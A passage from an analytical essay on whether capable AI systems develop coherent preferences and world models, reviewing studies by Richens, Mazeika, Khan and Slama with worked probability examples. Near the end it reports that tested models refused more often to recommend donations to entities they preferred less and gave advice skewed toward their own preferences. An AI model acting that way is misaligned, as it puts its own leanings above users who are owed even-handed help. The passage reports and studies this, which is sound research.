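Another way to supply the missing premise is to assume that an agent is good at something. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General Agents Need World Models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

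An observer can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent must either raise a red flag and get at most k openings in ten presses, or raise a blue flag and get more than k. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a competent agent raises the blue flag when k is 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it raises the red flag when k is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens on about three presses in ten.

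In general, if the true probability is p, the observer's error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an optimal agent, a probability of 0.5 and goals of 201 steps, this is 0.05. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, it rises to about 0.07. Longer goals make the estimate more precise.

The bound does not constrain two of Drexler's agents because its denominator is zero for both. A null agent never raises a flag, so it fails every goal of this kind, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound infinite. For an agent that pursues only one-step goals, n is 1 and the bound is also infinite. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal performance on one-step goals need not reveal the probabilities.

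The theorem can still apply to an indifferent agent. A robot that values everything equally could still follow a program that achieves whatever goal someone types in, as the indifferent chess robot followed a chess program. Its behaviour would then contain an accurate model of the world, even though it didn't care what happened there. The theorem thus connects competence with knowledge, but implies nothing about which goals the agent would choose for itself. It does rule out a trivial agent that only twitches, because such an agent cannot carry out a wide range of instructions.

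### Do more capable models answer more consistently?

If training pushes systems towards coherence, more capable models should have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, asked each question repeatedly with the outcomes in both orders, and fitted utilities to the answers.

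Their model treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This allows for hesitation, which the VNM theorem does not.

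Larger models gave more consistent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of the comparisons between three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. The utilities that larger models assigned to lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the prizes. On open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence for Grace's side, since the axioms rule out far more patterns of answers over 500 outcomes than over a handful.

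The method treats a habit of picking by position as indifference. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time when the pair is shown in both orders. Averaging the two orders makes the model look indifferent, even though its choices don't depend on what the outcomes are. With enough pairs like this, the habit would appear as a constant utility function.

The finding that attracted most attention was that GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined this result as an example of how much such findings depend on the design of the test. When they added a neutral option, the model mostly chose it. A forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a large difference in utility. The model's preferences may well be consistent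 for outcomes it clearly ranks, but the exchange rate between lives looks much less reliable.

Imitation of human text might also explain part of the consistency. People seldom write that they prefer peace to war, war to famine and famine to peace, so a model that predicts human text well will seldom produce such a cycle. Larger models predict text better, so they would give more consistent answers even if training had put no pressure on any preferences of their own. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare models that predict text equally well but have had different amounts of training on results.

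Someone can have a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes without acting on it, like the Weather Watcher who preferred sun to rain. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) tested whether five leading models acted on their stated preferences about various entities. All five had consistent preferences and, without being told to, gave donation advice that matched them. They also refused more often to recommend donations to entities they preferred less.

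The preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. On a reading comprehension test, two models did slightly better when the questions concerned entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. On longer agentic tasks, Slama and colleagues found no sign that preferences affected performance. Giving advice is close to answering a question about preferences, so their agreement is unsurprising. The agentic tasks come closer to testing whether a model will act on its stated preferences, although a model might also perform equally well for everyone because it was trained to.
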